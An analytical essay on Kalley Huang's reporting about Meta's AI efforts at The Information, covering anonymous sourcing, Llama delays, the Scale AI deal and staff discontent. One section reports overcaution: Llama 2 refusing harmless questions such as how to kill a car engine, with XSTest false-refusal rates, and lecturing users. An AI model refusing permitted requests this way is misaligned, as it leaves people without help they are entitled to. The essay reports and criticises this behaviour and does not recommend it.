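# Kalley Huang's reporting on AI companies at The Information, 2023–2025

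## Kalley Huang's beat at The Information and how her stories were sourced

Kalley Huang is a technology journalist who reported for The Information, a subscription news site in San Francisco, from April 2023 until December 2025. For most of that time she covered Meta, the parent company of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, as it tried to catch up with OpenAI and other rivals in artificial intelligence. Her AI stories dealt largely with events inside the company, such as a model's delay, the arrival of researchers, or executives' discussions of a possible deal. Such stories usually rely on unnamed sources, so readers need some way to judge how far to trust the stories.

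A few terms recur in Huang's stories. Llama is Meta's family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. Meta began releasing Llama models in 2023 for others to download and use. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone may download. Meta and many news reports call this "open source". Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's products or paid service. Meta AI is Meta's chatbot, built into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and the company's smart glasses.

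### From data reporter to the Meta beat

Huang studied statistics at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. She worked for The Texas Tribune, The Dallas Morning News and the El Paso Times before a technology fellowship at The New York Times. The Information then hired her as a data reporter, as Chris Roush of the trade site Talking Biz News reported in *The Information hires Huang as a data reporter* (2023). Later that year she moved to the Meta beat, according to Talking Biz News.

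Huang returned to the Times in December 2025 to cover Apple. The memo announcing her return, reprinted by Roush (2025) in *Huang rejoins NY Times to cover Apple*, mentions stories she wrote as a fellow about universities reworking their teaching after ChatGPT arrived, young people using TikTok as a search tool, and a fashion for 20-year-old digital cameras. It also lists her scoops on Meta, her work on a premium newsletter, and a feature on OpenAI's growing resemblance to Meta.

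In the memo the Times wrote to celebrate hiring her, Mike Isaac, a Times reporter who had competed with her, said her Meta reporting "routinely made me jealous". A competitor is well placed to notice who gets to a story first, and reporters don't often admit envy, but Isaac was also welcoming a new colleague. His remark is better evidence of her speed and access than of her accuracy.

### Who pays for The Information

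Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded The Information in late 2013 and owns it. On the site's "About Us" page, she describes the founding idea as deeply reported articles about technology that readers "won't find elsewhere". Before deciding what to cover, she asked six people in technology and finance what they wanted to read, according to CJR's *Inside (The) Information* (2016). She then left routine company announcements to other reporters.

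The Information charged $399 for an annual subscription in 2016 and still charged that in October 2026. A Pro subscription, with a list price of $999, adds databases and more than 60 company organisation charts. Axios' *The Information launches new subscription product for data and charts* (2023) described the Pro tier as a product for professionals. The site had about 45,000 paying subscribers in 2022. It describes them to advertisers as startup founders, venture capitalists and technology decision makers.

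Such readers have practical uses for news from inside a company. A founder building a product on Llama wants to know that the next version is late before Meta announces it. An investor wants to hear that a startup is looking for a buyer, and a recruiter wants to know whose researchers are unhappy. Companies choose when to make official announcements and tend to leave out setbacks. Demand from these readers helps explain why so much of Huang's work concerns hires, delays, deals and changes of management. Those subjects are weak evidence of her own opinions on AI.

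The audience also includes the people she wrote about. CJR reported that by 2016 the subscribers included 10 of the 11 most highly valued technology companies, as well as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Evan Spiegel of Snap. Zuckerberg was also a groomsman at Lessin's wedding in 2012. He had bought her husband Sam's startup in 2010 and given him a job at Facebook, which Sam left in 2014.

Lessin answered complaints of coziness by arguing that subscribers know the industry and would stop respecting, and paying for, a site that printed puff pieces. Huang's work gives this some support. In one of her stories, a Meta AI researcher likened the company's culture to metastatic cancer, which a site doing favours for friends would be unlikely to publish. Still, a list of published stories doesn't include any that an editor may have turned down.

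The commercial argument also depends on subscribers covering most of the costs. In *How The Information has thrived in the past decade*, Roush (2023) quoted a Vanity Fair article from the site's tenth anniversary that described its scoops as free of advertising. In *The Information's Lessin explains its growth*, Roush (2026) reported that by September 2026 Lessin was saying that growth came from advertising and sponsorship and that subscriptions were the harder part of the business. She acknowledges business deals, such as event sponsorships, with companies the site covers, and says they never affect coverage.

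### Fifty bylines

Ten of Huang's author pages at The Information, as they stood in October 2025, list 50 items. They cover roughly six months of her more than two and a half years there, from Meta's first-quarter 2025 results to the OpenAI feature. Forty-three concern Meta, counting two on plans by Instagram and TikTok for television apps. Of the other seven, two are about Cognition, an AI startup that had just taken over another, Windsurf. Two are about Snap, one is about OpenAI, one is about the chatbot company Character.AI, and one is a conference report.

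Some of the Meta stories on the list cover subjects other than AI, such as advertising on WhatsApp, an antitrust trial and a shareholder lawsuit over privacy. Three items deal with Meta's investment in Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang ran. OpenAI appears in six headlines and Google in four.

Ten of the 50 stories are labeled "Exclusive", which The Information uses for stories it presents as its own new reporting. For some of these, the author pages also list a brief, a short item with the same news.

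| Subject of the exclusive | Byline on the exclusive | Byline on the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's change to its rules on publishing research | Huang, Cory Weinberg | none listed |
| Possible use of Google and OpenAI models in Meta's apps | Huang, Stephanie Palazzolo | Huang |
| Meta's cloud deal with Google | Kevin McLaughlin, Huang | Huang |
| Character.AI's talks about a sale or new funding | Natasha Mascarenhas, Huang, Valida Pau | none listed |
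| Cognition's buyout offer to Windsurf staff | Mascarenhas, Huang | Mascarenhas, Huang |
| Meta's search for AI video deals | Rocket Drew, Palazzolo, Huang | none listed |
| A Meta AI researcher's attack on company culture | Huang | Huang |
| Meta's hiring of four more OpenAI researchers | Huang | none listed |
| TikTok's and Instagram's plans for television apps | Kaya Yurieff, Huang | Yurieff, Huang |
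| Meta's bet on Alexandr Wang | Huang, Weinberg | none listed |

Huang wrote only two of the ten alone, and in five a colleague's name comes first, so "Huang's scoop" often refers to a team's work. Her most frequent partner was Palazzolo, with four stories, counting newsletters and features, followed by Weinberg, a finance editor, with three. Outside these 50 items, she wrote with Juro Osawa and Wayne Ma about the manufacture of Meta's headsets, according to The Information's *Wayne Ma* page. She and Ma also shared an exclusive on Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes the headsets.

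The briefs can mislead readers about who reported a story. McLaughlin is listed first on The Information's exclusive about the Google cloud deal, but the brief names only Huang. The brief for a long feature on facial recognition, which Huang wrote with Catherine Perloff, also names only Huang. If that feature and its brief count as one story, as does each of the five pairs in the table, the 50 items come to about 44 separate stories.

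Many briefs are not based on an exclusive. The format began in 2017 as commentary on other outlets' articles, according to Nieman Lab's *The Information's new Briefing is a continuous update of opinionated takes* (2017). In an interview that Talking Biz News excerpted, Lessin called it a way to tell subscribers about "the news we don't write". Poynter (2017) likewise said it added context to stories that The Information had not broken.

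In Huang's list, 33 items have no label, and most of them look like briefs. Some report public events, such as quarterly results, the launch of new smart glasses, and a judge's order that Zuckerberg testify. Others sound like scoops, such as an item on Meta's talks to raise $29 billion from private equity firms, but nothing in the listing indicates that Huang broke that story.

A story without the "Exclusive" label may still be original reporting. The features on facial recognition and on OpenAI carry the series name "The Big Read" where the label would otherwise appear, so ten is probably an undercount of the original stories. The Information applies the label itself to claim that it had the news first, which is separate from whether the news was right.

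### Reading the opening of the Llama 4 story

In April 2025 The Information published an exclusive by Huang about delays to Llama 4, Meta's next generation of models. Anyone can read the headline, a one-sentence summary and three paragraphs.

Huang opens with background that needs no source, saying that Meta had released Llama 3 a year earlier and developers had liked it. She then says that Llama 4 is behind schedule. Meta's schedule was internal, so this claim relies on the next paragraph, where she attributes the postponements, and Meta's current target of later that month, to "two people familiar with the matter". In the third paragraph, the same two people attribute the delay to disappointing test results and mention a worry about how the model compared with OpenAI's in spoken conversation. They are the source of all the inside information in the free text.

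The phrase "familiar with the matter" doesn't show how close the two sources were to the events. It could describe an engineer who ran the tests, a manager who sat in the planning meeting, or someone at another company who had heard the date from a friend at Meta. The sources could name reasoning and mathematics as the kinds of task on which the model fell short, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that at least one of them had seen the results or a summary. Both could also have got their information from the same colleague, in which case two sources are worth little more than one.

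Internal documents would strengthen the sourcing, because a reporter can check their dates and exact wording instead of relying on memory. The Information advertises them at least sometimes, as in a headline about another company, Mercor, that ends with "Documents Show", but the free paragraphs on Llama 4 don't mention any.

They contain no response from Meta either. Readers can learn a good deal when a company disputes only one date in a story, but they learn nothing from a refusal to comment.

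Some claims in the story were also easier to check later than others. Meta's own actions would show within weeks whether the release date was right, but outsiders could check what Meta "had hoped" for from its tests only if more insiders talked or documents came out.

### What unnamed sources can establish

Henry Blodget of Business Insider, quoted by Poynter, gave business reporters' standard defence of anonymous sourcing. He argued that hardly anyone in business has permission to talk to the press except the people who write press releases, so a reporter who wants to know what led up to a release must protect the people who were there. He conceded that some of these sources spin, exaggerate and plant information, knowing they will never have to defend it in public.

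Huang's biography at The Information asked people to contact her from a non-work device and gave her address on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Those precautions are sensible for employees who could lose their jobs for talking to her. The open invitation also means that her informants chose themselves, and people with a grievance or a side to advance in an internal argument have more reason to get in touch than people who are content. Two unhappy engineers can accurately describe a missed deadline and still be a poor guide to what the rest of the staff think.

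The usual remedy is to tell readers more about the source. The Society of Professional Journalists' code, quoted by iMediaEthics in *Does Business Insider have one of the most lax anonymous source policies?*, advises naming sources where feasible and giving the public as much information as possible about their reliability. The Intercept's *Editorial Policies and Procedures* asks its reporters and editors to justify each grant of anonymity and to corroborate the facts. By the Society's standard, "familiar with the matter" gives readers little information. Corroboration is harder to judge because readers don't see it happen. Huang and her editors knew who the two people were, and readers have to decide how far to trust that.

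Accounts of talks and plans need particular care. Huang's headlines are often of this type. For example, Meta's AI leaders "discuss" using other companies' models, and Character.AI is "in talks" to sell itself or raise money. Good sources can establish that such discussions took place, but not that they will lead to anything. The story may still be accurate if no deal follows, and a later deal makes it look stronger than its sourcing alone could. Reports of finished events, such as a hire, are easier to check, by seeing whether the person has joined the new employer.

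### What the paywall hides

Only subscribers can read past a story's opening paragraphs. Most other people learn the rest from outlets that have read the full story and summarised it. A summary may keep the most striking detail but omit the number of sources, or change "two people said" to "reportedly" and then to a plain statement of fact. Summaries can also make a story look better supported than it is, since five outlets repeating one report from The Information are all relying on the same two sources.

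Lessin writes on The Information's "About Us" page that The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, Bloomberg and others have followed its stories thousands of times. "Followed" can mean that another newsroom confirmed the story with its own sources, or that it rewrote the story with a credit. Later coverage helps confirm one of Huang's exclusives when it adds evidence that did not come from The Information, such as a second set of sources, a document, a statement from the company, or the event itself.

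## Llama's safeguards, delays and costs

Huang's stories about Llama are among her easiest to check, because Meta later released most of the models and described how it had trained them. The earliest story, from February 2024, was about a complaint that Llama 2 was too cautious.

### Too "safe"

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and used it to run Meta AI. Sylvia Varnham O'Regan and Huang reported in The Information that Llama 2's safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse some requests, kept it from answering a broad range of controversial questions. Senior leaders at Meta and some of the researchers who had worked on the model thought this made it look too "safe", and the company wanted Llama 3 to do better. The reporters attributed this to "people who work at Meta". Meta declined to comment.

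In a newsletter for The Information the next day, Huang described asking Meta AI how to kill the engine of a car. The chatbot refused, apparently because of the word "kill", and gave a short lecture about harmful and illegal activities. Huang didn't rely on unnamed sources for this account, but one refusal doesn't show how common the problem was.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues had already measured these false refusals in *XSTest* (2023). They wrote 250 harmless questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, that resemble dangerous ones. With Meta's original system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's question, the largest chat version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, it still fully refused 14%, compared with 6.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers attributed the refusals to oversensitivity to particular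 words, which fits Huang's example. They also noted that Meta's developers had dropped the system prompt after this and other criticism. The false refusals were therefore public knowledge by February 2024, and the news in The Information was that Meta's leaders were also unhappy about the model's caution.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's researchers handled the problem. They tracked the violation rate, which is how often a model gives an answer that breaks a safety policy, and the false refusal rate, which is how often it refuses a harmless prompt. A model that refused everything would have a violation rate of 0% and a false refusal rate of 100%. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 dangerous questions and 100 harmless ones. It gives forbidden answers to 2 of the dangerous questions and refuses 30 of the harmless ones, so its violation rate is 2% and its false refusal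 rate is 30%. After retraining, it gives 4 forbidden answers and refuses 8 harmless questions. The model is now much more useful, but it also breaks the rules twice as often.

To lower both numbers, Meta collected "borderline" prompts, which look like dangerous requests but deserve a helpful answer. One asked how to steal the spotlight from a friend. The researchers trained Llama 3 on good answers to these prompts and refusals of dangerous ones, and adjusted the proportions of each. Smaller models needed a larger share of safety examples because they were worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Meta also wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals and rewrote older training examples to match it, in order to reduce the kind of lecturing Huang had received.

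Llama 3 still had safeguards. In Meta's own tests, the largest Llama 3 model broke safety rules much less often than a rival open-weight model, but refused more harmless prompts. The researchers acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce these figures because the test questions were internal to Meta.

Most of the evidence that Llama 3 made fewer false refusals than Llama 2 comes from Meta. On the model card, the document that accompanies the download, Meta described Llama 3 as "significantly less likely to falsely refuse" than its predecessor, and credited feedback from developers. Meta's launch announcement (2024) made a similar claim, and neither document gave a figure. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) offers some outside support. It tested prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona from a particular social group, and found that later Llama models made substantially fewer false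 refusals than earlier ones.

The February story was mainly about contentious political questions, which differ from questions about killing engines. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. These figures also come from an internal test and leave out Llama 2, but they confirm that Meta kept moving in the direction Huang and Varnham O'Regan had described.

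Huang's May 2025 feature with Catherine Perloff covered another limit that Meta had set for itself and later reconsidered. Facebook had shut down its facial recognition system in 2021. According to the headlines in The Information, Meta had since renewed work on the technology "as Privacy Worries Fade" and had discussed adding it to smart glasses. Glasses that recognise faces affect passers-by who never chose to use them, whereas a chatbot that wrongly refuses a question mainly inconveniences the person asking.

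### Four rooms for DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese startup backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that it said performed as well as competing models at a fraction of the cost. Huang and Stephanie Palazzolo reported that Meta responded by setting up four "war rooms" of engineers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (2025) that two of the groups were to work out how High-Flyer had made DeepSeek cheap to train and run. A third was to find out what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth was to consider redesigning Llama along DeepSeek's lines.

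Other summaries gave less detail. TipRanks mentioned only training costs for the first two groups and left out the redesign group. The Decoder's *Meta reportedly prepares to launch Llama 4 after delays and internal overhaul*, which summarised a later story by Huang, referred to "several" rooms working on costs and data. The accounts don't contradict one another, but the shorter ones omit the group whose subject was most visible in the next Llama.

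The description of the rooms came from one unnamed employee, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The story cited two employees with direct knowledge of Meta's efforts to catch up. It also reported that Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had told colleagues that DeepSeek's model might outperform even the next version of Llama. Meta told The Information that it regularly evaluated competitors' models, without confirming or denying that the rooms existed.

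Llama 4's design later gave the story some support. Llama 3 was a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters to process every token (a word or piece of a word). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta chose this design over a "mixture of experts" to make training more stable. Nine months later, Meta switched to a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion, about 4%, for each token, which makes it cheaper to run.

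According to The Decoder, Huang reported that Meta had debated this design change for more than a year and that DeepSeek's success with the same approach was a turning point. The released model confirms the change, but the explanation for it comes only from Huang's sources. A debate that long means Meta was considering the idea well before DeepSeek's R1.

DeepSeek also raised doubts about Meta's spending. Two days before the war rooms story, Mark Zuckerberg had announced that Meta would spend up to $65 billion on AI in the coming year. Part of the case for spending that much is that the best models need the most computing power, so a company that can afford more chips and data centres should stay ahead. If a much smaller firm could match the leaders cheaply, the extra chips would give Meta a smaller lead than investors had been told to expect. DeepSeek had also released its model for others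 to use, so it competed directly with Llama for developers.

However, cheaper methods would let Meta get more out of the chips it bought, and it needed a lot of computing power just to run a chatbot inside its apps, no matter how little the training cost. Meta seems to have taken that view, or at least not to have panicked, since in April it still planned to spend up to $65 billion.

### Llama 4 arrives

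Huang's April 2025 exclusive in The Information reported that Meta planned to release Llama 4 later that month, after postponing it at least twice, but might delay it again. Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, with no further postponement on Saturday 5 April, within days of the story and earlier than she had reported. According to The Decoder's summary, Meta was also considering putting Llama 4 into Meta AI before releasing the weights, but it did both on the same day.

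Huang's sources had also described disappointing results on reasoning and maths during development. Meta came close to confirming this in its launch announcement, where its engineers wrote that some of their training methods could over-constrain a model and lead to "suboptimal accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding, and math domains". They had responded by discarding many of the easy training examples and concentrating on harder prompts. Meta presented this as a lesson learned and didn't connect it to any delay.

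Huang's sources also worried that Llama 4 would be worse than OpenAI's models at spoken conversation. The launch was a poor test of this because, according to the technical survey *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), the released models take in text and images and produce only text and code.

Meta promoted Maverick with a high score on LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. But the score came from an "experimental chat version", so developers who downloaded Maverick couldn't assume it would do as well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the Llama 4 family as having fallen "significantly behind" its rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta didn't release a reasoning model, one that works through a problem step by step before answering, until April 2026. The weakness that Huang's sources described therefore continued after Llama 4.

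The largest model in the family, Behemoth, had nearly two trillion parameters. Meta only previewed it in April 2025, and claimed that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on several science and maths tests. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed it again. Crouse's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (2025) recounted that Meta had first planned to launch Behemoth at its April developer conference, then moved the launch to June and later to the autumn. Some employees doubted that it improved enough on earlier models to justify a release, and senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team.

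Huang wrote a brief on the delay, but the Journal had reported it first. Meta reorganised its AI division that summer and never released Behemoth. A page of technical notes titled *Llama 4* attributes this to poor performance.

### Asking others to pay

Also in April 2025, Huang and Erin Woo reported, citing four people briefed on the discussions, that Meta had spent the past year asking other companies to help pay for Llama's training. Gruber (2025) quoted the story at length. Meta's most serious talks were with Amazon and Microsoft, and it also discussed the idea with Databricks, IBM, Oracle and representatives of at least one Middle Eastern investor. The talks about a "Llama Consortium" were still going on at the start of 2025. Two of the sources said Meta was worried about the rising cost of developing AI.

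Meta mainly wanted money but also asked for servers and other resources. In return, it discussed promoting its partners' services alongside Llama, for example by sending an executive to speak at a partner's conference. It also discussed giving partners more insight into how it trained the model. Only one of the four sources described these offers. Gruber ridiculed the conference appearances, but the training insight could have been worth something, since partners couldn't get it by downloading Llama.

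Meta faced what economists call a free-rider problem, because a partner could have the model without paying. Suppose Llama is worth $50 million to a cloud company, which earns money by renting computers to customers who run it. If Meta is going to train and release the model anyway, the company gets that $50 million whether or not it contributes. Contributing $20 million makes sense only if the conference speaker and the training insight are worth that much, or if Llama would be noticeably worse without the money.

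Meta's Llama 3 announcement had already listed several of the companies it approached, including Amazon's cloud service, Databricks, IBM and Microsoft, among the places where the model would be available. Google's cloud was also on the list, so Amazon would have been helping to pay for a model that a competitor could offer too. Llama's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, but few companies are that large, and the rule didn't require smaller users to share the cost.

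Siegler gave the same explanation in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, writing that Meta found no takers because nobody pays for what they can get free. This is an outsider's reading, and Amazon and Microsoft may have declined for other reasons, including their investments in rival AI developers.

*Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because the company didn't depend on selling access to models. He was right that Meta lost few sales by giving Llama away, but it also gained few, and training costs kept rising. Of Huang's reporting on Llama, her story with Woo gives the best evidence that people inside Meta saw this as a problem before the company changed its release policy.

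### Closed models, then open ones again

In July 2025 Huang published a brief headlined "Meta Discusses Developing Closed AI Models". Eli Tan of The New York Times had reported the story first, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. They said Alexandr Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer, and a few senior colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model. Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model* credited the Times on 14 July. Huang's author page at The Information lists her brief without the "Exclusive" label.

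Siegler wrote that Huang "backs up" Tan's Times story, and wondered whether staff who favoured open models were leaking to both reporters to pressure their bosses. Huang's brief is a second confirmation only if she had her own sources. Briefs often pass on other outlets' reporting, and the headline alone doesn't show whether hers did.

A Meta spokesperson responded that the company's position on open source was "unchanged" and that it expected to keep training both open and closed models. Zuckerberg soon signalled that Meta would not release all of its most advanced models. In December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta might launch a new model, code-named Avocado, in the spring as a closed model it could charge for.

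Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. Outside Meta's own products, only selected partners could use the model, through a private API preview. Fortune pointed out that this made Muse Spark even less open than its rivals' paid models, which any customer could use. Meta said it hoped to release future versions openly.

| Release | Model | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
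| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Weights to download, with Meta's permission needed above 700 million monthly users |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Weights to download from launch day |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's own products, plus a private API preview for selected partners |
| By October 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights to download, for a smaller model of 30 billion parameters |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights to download, under a licence with limited commercial terms |

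Muse Spark Open is the open-weight release of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). It has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Maverick. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), many developers can use it for free, and Meta gave it extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. A developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

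The spokesperson's "mix of open and closed models" therefore proved accurate, but "unchanged" did not. Meta had released the weights of its largest Llama 3 model, whereas it now withholds those of its best models. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta launched a more capable model, Muse Wonder, days before Muse Spark Open, and counts only Glimmer and Muse Spark Open as open-weight models in the series. Siegler had predicted roughly this arrangement in July 2025, with the newest models closed and some older or smaller ones open. The talks that Tan and Huang reported did take place, but Meta's eventual policy was less drastic than readers of either headline might have expected.

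## Meta's reorganised AI division: the Scale AI deal, recruitment and staff discontent

Alexandr Wang had been at Meta for only about a month when he and his colleagues discussed a closed model in July 2025. Between May and October that year, Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI organisation and put Wang in charge of it. Huang reported on each stage and was sometimes the first to do so.

| Date in 2025 | Change at Meta | Huang's coverage |
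|---|---|---|
| 27 May | The generative AI group splits into two teams | Item without the "Exclusive" label |
| 12 June | Meta announces its investment in Scale AI | Exclusive with Cory Weinberg on why Zuckerberg wanted Wang |
| 30 June | Zuckerberg announces Meta Superintelligence Labs | Item without the label |
| 19 August | The new division splits into four groups | Exclusive four days earlier |
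| 22 October | Meta cuts about 600 AI jobs | Item without the label |

The May split, which lasted twelve weeks, was the mildest of these changes. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) described a memo in which Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, divided the work between two teams. A products team took the Meta AI chatbot and the AI features in Meta's apps, and a unit called AGI Foundations took Llama, along with work on reasoning and voice. Cox wanted the teams to depend less on each other, and nobody lost a job. PYMNTS's *Meta Reorganizes GenAI Team to Accelerate Product Rollouts* credits both Axios and The Information for the news.

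### Nearly $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI

Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale AI in 2016 to sell the human labour that AI developers need. *Meta ramps up AI efforts* (O'Brien, 2025) gives the example of workers who drew boxes around pedestrians in street photos so that self-driving cars could learn to recognise them. After ChatGPT appeared, Scale found a new market in helping companies refine the training data for their language models and test the results. Its customers included Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

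Bloomberg reported over a weekend in early June that Meta was considering a large investment in Scale. According to Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset*, Bloomberg and The New York Times then reported that Wang would join Meta to lead a new research team. Platformer confirmed many of the details with its own sources.

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. The money went to Scale's existing shareholders, including employees with vested shares. Wang moved to Meta with a small group of colleagues but kept his seat on Scale's board. Meta also agreed to spend much more on Scale's services.

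Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which implied a valuation of about $29 billion for the whole company. Investors had valued Scale at $13.8 billion in 2024, when the same stake would have cost about $6.8 billion. Scale may have grown in the meantime, but Meta was also paying for Wang and his colleagues, so the $29 billion is a poor guide to what the labelling business was worth without them.

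Meta's 49% stake was just short of a majority, so Scale could still call itself independent. That mattered because Scale worked for Meta's competitors. The minority stake probably also made the deal look less like a takeover to regulators while Meta was defending itself in an antitrust case. O'Brien compares the deal with earlier ones in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the leaders of AI startups without formally buying the companies. Scale's independence may not have reassured its customers much. One person told Platformer that Scale expected Google DeepMind and OpenAI to leave because they feared Meta would learn from how they used the service.

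Huang and Weinberg's exclusive in The Information was about why Zuckerberg wanted Wang. They wrote that Llama was falling behind its competitors, especially on complex tasks, and that Zuckerberg had increasingly turned to Wang for advice. They called Wang an unlikely choice, "essentially a business guy with technical chops", whose company did work that Silicon Valley insiders looked down on. Until then, Zuckerberg had been courting elite researchers.

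Zuckerberg and Wang later confirmed the main point on a podcast, where they described how their partnership began (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). In April 2025, soon after the poor reception of Llama 4, Zuckerberg messaged Wang to ask whether he had time for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. He advised relying on a few very good people and being willing to start from scratch.

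They gave this friendly interview after their new app had done well, and people tend to tidy up such stories in hindsight. Still, their account matches what Huang and Weinberg had reported more than a year earlier. It also helps explain the choice of a "business guy", because Zuckerberg said he needed someone who could persuade top researchers to leave their labs, and Wang had spent years selling to those labs.

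### Soup and nine-figure offers

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs on 30 June, bringing the company's AI teams together under Wang. "Superintelligence" is AI that surpasses human intelligence. By then he was recruiting in person. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, he visited researchers at home and sometimes brought homemade soup. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later.

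The reported pay figures are among the least reliable in the coverage. Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg story in which sources said that Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models team, would get tens of millions of dollars a year. Wired reported packages of up to $300 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called such statements false and said people had "misrepresented" the company's pay "all over the place". Some of the disagreement may arise because a total that is spread over several years, and depends partly on targets or the share price, can look very different from what a researcher receives.

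### "Metastatic cancer"

In July 2025 Huang reported on an essay of about 2,000 words that Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who had worked on Llama, posted on Workplace, Meta's internal message board, as he left the company. *Meta researcher criticizes company's AI culture in scathing essay* (2025) quotes him as saying he had yet to meet anyone in the generative AI group who "truly enjoys being there". He wrote that few people believed in the group's mission and that most didn't know what it was. According to NDTV's *Metastatic Cancer* (2025), he described a "culture of fear" and said that constant performance reviews and repeated layoffs discouraged creative work. He compared the problem to a cancer that had spread through the whole company, and Huang's headline used the comparison.

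Neither summary quotes a response from Meta. Both mention discussion of the essay inside the company, and The Information's sources said former employees were talking about it too.

The essay is good evidence of what Blankevoort thought, and he put his name to it, whereas most of Huang's stories depend on people readers can't identify. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the group of nearly 2,000, because he can't have known most of them well, and someone who has just resigned is more likely than those who stay to think the place is broken. However, The Information reported similar complaints from others in the group about infighting, burnout and a lack of focus.

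Joshua Saxe, who worked on security for Llama, later published a longer account under his own name, *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)* (Saxe, 2026). He agrees with Blankevoort about the missing mission and the effects of performance reviews. He says the company measured everyone's work, and employees chased bad metrics to look good at review time. He estimates that Meta pushed out about 20% of staff each year. Saxe always received the rating "greatly exceeds", so his criticism probably doesn't come from a grudge over his own reviews, though he recalls crying in a Saturday meeting when he was briefly in danger of failing.

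Saxe also explains how such a system could spoil a large project. When Zuckerberg announced a new priority, ambitious people rushed to join it whether or not they believed in it, and looked for the work most likely to get them promoted. Saxe thought this had happened first with virtual reality and then with AI. If he is right, hiring better researchers would not fix much of the problem.

But Saxe contradicts Blankevoort's claim that nobody enjoyed working there. He "loved" his time at Meta and called it the most exciting engineering culture he had ever been part of, even though he often daydreamed about quitting. He describes colleagues who argued from first principles, and says a stranger with a good idea could join an important project within a week. He mostly worked on security teams rather than in the generative AI group, which may partly explain the difference. Together, the two accounts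 make the complaints about reviews and direction fairly credible, but they don't show that most of the staff were miserable.

### Four groups

On 15 August Huang reported in The Information that Meta was planning its fourth restructuring of AI in six months. She cited three people familiar with the matter, two of whom described the new structure. Four days later Wang announced it in a memo that Bloomberg obtained. Urwin, in *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, describes the four groups:

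- TBD Lab, under Wang himself, develops Meta's main language models.
- FAIR, short for Fundamental AI Research, does long-term research. Rob Fergus directed it, and Yann LeCun, who had co-founded it in 2013, was its chief scientist.
- Products and Applied Research, under Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, puts the models and research into Meta's consumer products.
- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, provides the computing infrastructure that the other groups need.

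The memo also dissolved AGI Foundations, the unit Cox had set up in May. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* credits The Information with first reporting the plans, and Bloomberg and the Times with details of who would lead the groups. Huang's story had named five recruits, including Pang, whom Meta expected to be leads in TBD Lab.

In September Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors that TBD Lab had "a few dozen" people working on the next generation of models. The name stood for "to be determined", as Huang had reported, and Li said the placeholder had "stuck", according to Singh in *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers*. Named executives rarely confirmed Huang's anonymously sourced stories so directly. The count of four restructurings is harder to check, because the May split, the new division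 in June and the August plan make three, and Huang's opening paragraphs don't list the other one.

### Who may publish

FAIR had long published its research and released much of its software. In October, Huang and Weinberg reported in The Information that its researchers now had to put their work through an extra review before publishing it. Two people described the rule, and six said some members of FAIR saw it as restricting a freedom they had previously had. Two of the sources said it bothered LeCun so much that in September he mused to colleagues about quitting as FAIR's chief scientist.

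Heise's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson as telling The Information that the company had "not prevented researchers from publishing". This is consistent with the story, which described an extra review rather than a ban. Such a review might delay a paper by a week or stop it altogether, and the dispute depends largely on how often each happened.

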